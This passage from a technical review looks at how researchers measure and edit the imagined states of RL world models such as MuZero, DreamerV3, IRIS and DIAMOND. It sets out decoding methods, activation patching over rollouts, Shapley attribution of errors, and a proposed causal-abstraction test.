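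The results support the weaker claim that the marks for box movements affect what the agent does, and that some edits lead it to complete an entire alternative route. These edits have to achieve more than most swaps in small networks, because the agent must respond to a changing board for many moves. But there is no prediction for each mark along the way.

The wall experiments suggest how to produce two runs with different plans on the same board. An experimenter could block the short route in a source run until the network has planned the long one, then remove the wall. If the long plan survives, the experimenter could copy its activations into the same squares of a base run, in all three layers and at the same tick. The rules for extension and suppression would then predict which marks survive each tick while the agent stands still, and which moves it makes once it is free to act.

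## Measurements and interventions on trained world models

Some agents, unlike the Sokoban agents, have an explicit world model that they run forward without observations. Most published evidence on these models comes from measurements, in which researchers decode a quantity from an imagined state and compare it with what happened in the environment. Researchers have edited the state and followed the consequences in only a few studies.

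### How MuZero's imagined states degrade

MuZero is a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games by searching through imagined moves. One network encodes the current observation as a hidden state, another advances that state one action at a time, and a third computes a policy and a value from the state. The value is an explicit output that estimates how the game will turn out. MuZero's standard training doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the board or the screen.

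Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder that reconstructs observations from MuZero's hidden state. They trained five agents, on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder made little consistent difference to how well the agents played. But they trained it together with the rest of the network, so training favored hidden states that kept visual detail an ordinary MuZero agent might discard.

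Guei and colleagues then advanced the hidden state using the actions from recorded games and decoded it after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for a few steps but blurry by step 20. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, especially small moving objects and the score display. Some of the errors were present before any unrolling, since the decoder could not recover the ball in Breakout even from a state encoded directly from a real image. The model had also been unrolled for only 5 steps during training. When they started from the first frame and never corrected the state, the decoded Atari trajectories diverged from the real ones, while those for Go and Gomoku stayed close.

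They also measured errors at every timestep in 500 recent games and 500 games from early in training, for states imagined 5 steps ahead and for states imagined from the start of the game:

| Quantity | What the imagined version is compared with |
|---|---|
| Observation | The real observation |
| Reward (Atari only) | The real reward |
| Hidden state | The state encoded from the real observation |
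| Policy and value | The network's own policy and value for the real observation |

The last two rows measure consistency within the network. A value that is wrong in both runs counts as no error.

Errors mostly grew with the number of imagined steps and were larger on the early games, which the final network no longer saw in training. The growth was not always steady. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman the errors levelled off after about 100 steps, and in Go the network predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's. The levelling off suggests that the transition limits old errors, although any error between bounded quantities must eventually stop growing.

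In Gomoku, MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of a game, into positions that the rules don't allow. In one example, Black has already won and White then completes five in a row, but the value, which predicts the outcome, still favours Black. Guei and colleagues had the model imagine 100 steps past the end of 500 games. The value stayed accurate for about 10 of those steps, although decoded boards after the end of a game are blurry.

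One would expect this if the transition copied the outcome forward, but also if the value network recomputed it at every step from Black's winning row, which is still on the board. Only an edit could distinguish the two explanations, for example one that changes the stored result and leaves the stones unchanged.

MuZero's search also averages values over many imagined states, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive steps gave a much lower error than using single values. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were all in the same direction. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. An agent can therefore sometimes play well with a fairly poor world model.

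### Reward is a poor guide to the model

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested this on tasks simple enough that a good world model should be easy to learn: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, and LeWorldModel (LeWM). TD-MPC2 learns its world model from rewards and values without reconstructing images. LeWM learns only to predict its own next encoding, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions.

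Their main measure, latent rollout consistency, compares two states at the same moment. The world model imagines one of them from the start of an episode, using the recorded actions, and infers the other from the real observations. The score is an $R^2$, so 100% means exact agreement, 0 means no better than always predicting the average state, and negative scores are worse than that. A perfect score at every horizon requires

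$$\hat f\big(r(s),a\big) = r\big(f(s,a)\big)$$

where $s$ is the true state of the environment, $f$ its true dynamics, $r$ the encoding and $\hat f$ the learned transition. This is one-step consistency again, but with the environment as the low-level model and the world model as the high-level one. The measure therefore concerns model error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also require that different true states have different encodings, whereas causal abstraction allows the high-level model to discard information.

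The table shows the percentage consistency after 10 imagined steps on the cart-and-pole task. The agents received the true physical state, images, or images with the true velocities. In the last case, they received velocities only while observing, not during imagination.

| Agent | True state | Images | Images and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
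| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Velocities helped TD-MPC2 a great deal but did not help DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this is because Dreamer's posterior receives the velocities but its prior does not.

A model that scores well at 10 steps can score poorly at 30. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the velocities scored 79.5% at 10 steps and 5.0% at 30, yet earned a reward of 865, about as much as the version with the true state (878). By contrast, LeWM scored 96.7% at 10 steps from images but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from the true state. The full swing-up takes longer than the horizons tested, so accuracy over 10 steps may not be enough for LeWM's planner.

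To find out what the states contain, they trained a small non-linear network to decode each physical quantity from states inferred from real observations, and tested it on held-out episodes. They reported its error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled targets. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7%, and velocity errors between 3 and 22%. Velocity is harder to decode because a single image doesn't show it.

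The control network received the true physical state as input, not the world model's hidden state. Because its targets were shuffled, it could learn little more than a typical value, so it gives a common scale for comparing all the agents. It can't show whether training produced the information in the hidden state, since an untrained encoder might also preserve an object's position. Fitting a decoder to an untrained network would test that.

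The two measures need to be read together. With a single image as input, LeWM scored 79.4% on consistency, although its decoded velocities were worse than the control's. Consistency is measured in each model's own encoding, so if a model's state leaves out velocity, its transition has less to predict. A model could get a perfect score by encoding every input as the same few numbers.

Dreamer's randomness adds another difficulty. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged the states of 500 sampled rollouts before scoring them, which is reasonable for these tasks because their true dynamics are deterministic. But if half the rollouts put a ball in the left valley and half in the right, the average state would describe a ball in neither valley.

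### Has the information gone, or has its code moved?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fit their decoders to states inferred from real observations and also apply them to imagined states. This is common practice, but poor decoding on imagined states can have several causes. The world model may have predicted the wrong value and encoded it in the usual way. The imagined state may no longer contain the information, or may contain it in a form from which the decoder can't recover it.

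A small example shows how completely a decoder can confuse the last two cases. Suppose a state has two coordinates, one for position and one for velocity, which are independent and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In one network, each imagined step rotates this code by 9 degrees. A decoder fitted at step 0 still reads the first coordinate as the position. After a rotation of $\theta$ its score is

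$$R^2 = 2\cos\theta - 1$$

which is 0.41 after 5 steps and −1 after 10. In another network, the first coordinate has turned into pure noise by step 10. The old decoder's score is again −1. If we fit a new decoder to imagined states at step 10, it scores 1 on the rotated code and 0 on the noise.

The remedy is therefore to refit the decoder at each imagined step and test it on separate rollouts. If the new decoder succeeds where the old one failed, the information is still present but encoded differently. If both fail, the information is either gone or encoded in a way that kind of decoder can't read. Testing every decoder at every step can also reveal gradual changes in the encoding, because decoders will then score well at steps near the one they were fitted on and poorly at distant steps. If the encoding changes between steps, an alignment for an interchange intervention would need a separate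 map for each step.

Refitting the decoder on imagined states can hide the world model's errors. If the model always slows the ball by 2% per step, a decoder trained to recover the true position will correct for the slowing, and the error won't appear in the results. The refitted decoder shows how much information about the real environment the imagined states retain. To find out what the world model itself predicts, researchers have to examine outputs that the model uses, such as predicted rewards, or edit the state.

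Vakalis (2026) uses two checks in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* to rule out some of the simpler explanations. A decoder must first recover the quantity from real encoded states. It must then detect the effect of a changed action when the real environment carries out that action. Vakalis interprets the model's imagined effect of the same action only if the decoder passes both checks.

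On a simulated running cheetah, three LeWM networks passed the first two checks for torso speed. Five steps later, their imagined effects predicted the real effects far worse than assuming no effect, with $R^2$ between −6.33 and −3.36. But the overall change in the imagined state pointed in nearly the same direction as the change in the real encoded state, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. The part of the change that the decoder decodes as speed was nearly perpendicular to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

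A measure that averages over the whole state would have missed this failure. The state changed strongly, so the networks had not lost the effect of the action. But a fixed decoder can't distinguish between networks that imagined the wrong speed and networks that encoded the right speed differently, so it would be useful to test a refitted decoder as well. The pattern did not hold for five networks of another design, PreJEPA, which predicted almost none of the effect but didn't exaggerate it.

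Vakalis also found that in DreamerV3 the current value of a task variable could be read from the posterior distribution of $z$, but not from $h$ or the sample drawn from that posterior. This may be partly because the model computes $h_t$ before it receives the image at step $t$. Even so, failing to find a variable by probing $h$ alone is not enough to conclude that Dreamer doesn't represent it.

### Edits that change something

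*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two world models of Atari games. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens from the preceding sequence. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise, using the last four images as context. Neither is a recurrent network in the classical sense.

Zhang fitted linear and non-linear decoders to 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, using the true positions from the game's memory. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the best linear $R^2$ was 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and non-linear decoders reached 0.91 in both. Scores for the vertical position were lower, at 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, decoders for the ball scored at least 0.95 in both models. These models therefore encode the game state roughly linearly, at least in their best layers.

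In Breakout, the near-perfect decoding results for the paddle and the game score are less informative, because a linear decoder recovers both just as well from raw pixels. It can't recover the ball's position from raw pixels or from an untrained model, so the models had to learn to extract it. In IRIS, the image encoder does most of this extraction, reaching 0.83, and the transformer adds 0.02.

Zhang then moved the hidden state in IRIS along the decoder's direction $\hat w$:

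$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w$$

The size of the edit, $|\alpha|$, correlated at about 0.97 with the size of the change in the predicted next token, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This correlation does not show that the predicted ball moved in the intended direction, or that it moved at all.

Almost any direction would probably give the same correlation between edit size and divergence. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the edit's size in any direction that affects the output, and the correlation between evenly spaced numbers from zero upward and their squares is about 0.97. The divergences were small, 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle at $\alpha = 40$, so this approximation may well apply. Random directions of the same length would be the obvious control, but Zhang doesn't report one for these edits.

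The reported edits also cover only one layer of IRIS in Breakout, and only one prediction ahead. They give no evidence about rollouts.

### What remains after the edit stops

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, follow edits over a rollout in three models: DreamerV3, DIAMOND and the transformer world model STORM. They edit the fifth step of each model's imagined rollout, then let the model run freely for eight more steps. The edited and unedited runs share the same actions and random numbers, so any difference between them comes from the edit.

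Yao and colleagues' reference edit replaces an activation in the imagined run with the corresponding one computed from the real image at that step. In DreamerV3, it replaces the prior's probabilities for $z$ with the posterior's and does not edit $h$. Geiger and colleagues treat this kind of activation patching as an interchange intervention. Yao and colleagues then measure how much closer the decoded images come to the real ones, using a different score for each task. The table gives DreamerV3's gains over the unedited run, in percentage points.

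| Task | At the edited step | Average over the next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, an open-world survival game | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| CoinRun, a platform game | 1.06 | 1.20 |

The gains are small but positive, and in two of the three tasks they are larger after the edit than during it. The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, although its benefit shrank as the horizon grew in five of them.

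Undoing part of the edit gave the most useful result for causal abstraction. One step after the edit, Yao and colleagues restored either $h$ or $z$ to its value in the unedited run and followed the rollout to step 24. Restoring $z$ preserved most of the later effect, while restoring $h$ removed it. The edit enters through $z$ and passes into $h$ at the next transition, much as the velocity edits in the disc network passed from the input units to the memories. Restoring both reproduced the unedited future exactly, as it must, which confirms that no other part of the model carried the effect.

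They also tested ten editors that must infer the correction without the real image's activations, including versions of Liu and Chen's low-rank edit and of distributed alignment search. Most gains were small. On DreamerV3, the low-rank edit improved Cartpole by 1.09 points over the eight steps but had no clear effect on Crafter. The editors had only 15 to 36 training events per task, and 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task did worse on new data than in validation. These failures are therefore weak evidence that suitable subspaces don't exist.

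Most editors learned to correct only the edited step. When Yao and colleagues instead trained one of them on the four steps after the edit, with the world model frozen, its average gain for DIAMOND on Cartpole rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. Results elsewhere were mixed, and in CoinRun the same change worsened DIAMOND's predictions.

*RolloutFaith* does not test causal abstraction because it has no high-level model. It counts an edit as good if the edit brings the images closer to reality, so its score combines the edit's effect with the world model's error.

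### Which timesteps decide the outcome

An imagined rollout may contain many errors, only some of which affect the result. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, a technical report from May 2026, Li, Lee and colleagues take a policy that does well in a world model but badly in reality, and divide the lost return among timesteps. They replace the real transitions in a recorded real run with the model's at a chosen set of steps, then measure how much of the lost return this recovers.

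A step's share of the gap in return between real and model transitions is its Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. This is the average change in return when the step switches from real to model transitions, if the steps switch one at a time in random order. The Shapley values add up to the whole gap.

A run of 1,750 steps has too many subsets to test them all. Li and colleagues therefore split the run into two blocks, estimate a value for each, discard any block with a negligible value, and split the rest again. About 11 rounds of halving reduce the blocks to single steps. This works if only a few steps matter and their effects have the same sign. If two errors cancel within a block, the method could discard both.

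In the Pong example, the screen goes black at 15 random moments, and the agent's score falls from 21 to 15. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, cause the drop. The agent loses the first resulting point more than 50 steps after the blackout, so a search for errors near the lost point would have missed the cause. For runs of 3,000 steps, the method found the responsible blackouts with 156 simulated rollouts.

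These experiments use the original game in place of a trained world model and a modified game in place of reality, so the researchers know in advance which steps should be blamed. A learned model makes small errors at every step, which may violate the assumption that only a few matter.

Replacing real transitions is also difficult because, once a replacement has changed the state, there is no recording of what would really have happened next. In Li and colleagues' formula for computing these runs, the world model generates the transitions from that point until the run returns to the recorded state. An early replacement can therefore also remove real disturbances that would have come later.

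Shapley values don't show how the steps combine. Suppose a policy loses 6 points because of two errors. If correcting either one alone recovers all 6, each gets a value of 3. If correcting one recovers nothing and correcting both recovers all 6, each still gets 3. Only the individual runs show whether a single edit would be enough.

An explanation's error could be attributed to individual steps in the same way. An experimenter could take a variable's value from the high-level model at some steps and let the network compute it at the others, then determine which steps account for the final abstraction error. This would complement a plot of accuracy over the horizon, which shows when a disagreement becomes visible but not when it began.

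### A test of the predicted outcome in Dreamer

No published study appears to have swapped a predicted outcome between two imagined rollouts of a Dreamer agent and compared the result with a high-level model. However, all the parts of such a test exist, and the studies above help settle most of the design choices.

For example, an agent trained on the rolling ball can push the ball and receives a reward at step 10 if the ball has reached position 9. The high-level model contains the outcome $y$, the final position under a given sequence of actions, and copies it forward at every step. If we transfer $y$ from a source rollout to a base rollout at step 5, the model predicts that the base rollout will end where the source rollout would have ended. Step 5 leaves enough time for the edit to have an effect. The experimenter should then repeat the test at other steps, first with the same subspace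 and then with a refitted one.

The main edit should replace a subspace of $h_5$ found by distributed alignment search, then sample $z_5$ from the prior given the edited $h_5$. In imagination the distribution of $z$ depends only on $h$, so the only information $z$ can add about the outcome is the result of the random draw. Yao and colleagues' restoration experiment also suggests that $h$ carries effects forward. A separate run should swap $z_5$ alone to measure how much of the outcome the draw itself determines. Swapping all of $h_5$ and $z_5$ must reproduce the source's future exactly when actions and noise match, so that swap only tests the code.

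**Sampling noise.** Dreamer draws each component of $z$ from a set of categories. One way is to add a random number to the log-probability of each category and pick the largest total. The experimenter can save these random numbers and reuse them in the base, source and edited runs. An edit can still change which category is picked, but that change is then an effect of the edit. The experimenter should repeat the test with many saved sets and count the results separately, since averaging the states would mix distinct futures. It also makes sense to begin with pairs whose outcomes hardly depend on the noise, because $h_5$ can't contain the answer if the draws after step 5 decide whether the ball goes in.

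Both rollouts should use the same recorded actions. Otherwise a source ball may miss only because the actor braked, and its outcome would have no clear meaning in the base run. Once the edit works with fixed actions, a second version can let the actor choose its actions after step 5, again with shared random numbers. The difference between the two versions' results is the effect that passes through the actor.

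**Choice of pairs.** A learned subspace might contain the ball's velocity or position instead of its outcome, and many pairs would not reveal this. Suppose that the actions are zero, there is no friction, and the base ball is at position 5 with velocity 1, so that it ends at 10 and earns the reward. Two sources, both of which miss, can separate the explanations:

| Source at step 5 | Source ends at | Base after swapping the outcome | Base after swapping velocity only | Base after swapping position only |
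|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0, velocity 1.6 | 8 | 8, no reward | 13, reward | 5, no reward |
| Position 6, velocity 0.4 | 8 | 8, no reward | 7, no reward | 11, reward |

Only swapping the outcome removes the reward in both cases. The high-level model would need the position as a second variable to also predict the ball's route to position 8.

Muratore and Mathis point out that interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so the test should use as many outputs as the rollout provides: the predicted reward, the prediction of whether the episode continues, and the decoded position at every step after the swap. It should also compare quantities that the edit should leave unchanged, such as the position of a second ball.

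Decoded images need more care. Yao and colleagues had planned to include Breakout, but their detector did not find the ball in any of 1,992 frames imagined by DreamerV3. It would be safer to refit a position decoder to the imagined states at each step than to look for the ball in the decoded images.

A few controls would make a good score much more convincing. Random subspaces of the same dimension should fail, as should subspaces that the same search finds in an untrained Dreamer model. Swapping in values from a source with the same outcome as the base but a different position should leave the reward unchanged. The experimenter can also restore the edited subspace to its base value one step after the swap. If the new outcome survives, the network has already passed it to other parts of $h$, and a fixed map to that subspace would show where the outcome enters but not where it is kept afterwards.

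Data should not be an obstacle, because imagined rollouts can supply thousands of pairs, whereas the editors in *RolloutFaith* were limited to a few dozen real events. The training objective should cover rewards and positions over several later steps, and the test should use starting states that were not used in fitting.

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, software that gives different world models a common interface. It can record activations by name and timestep, run a model in imagination, and replay a trajectory while overwriting a chosen activation. Users can make a one-shot edit at a single timestep or hold an edit over a range of timesteps. Inactive hooks added about 12% to the running time of each step, and recording every activation made a step almost seven times as slow.

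The package includes an adapter for DreamerV3, but Challagundla and colleagues describe it as alpha software and demonstrate the analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model without actions or rewards. Some adapters reimplement an architecture instead of loading published weights. Anyone using the package for the test would first have to confirm that the DreamerV3 adapter reproduces a trained agent's unedited rollouts. They would also have to add the distributed alignment search and the shared random numbers if the package lacks them.
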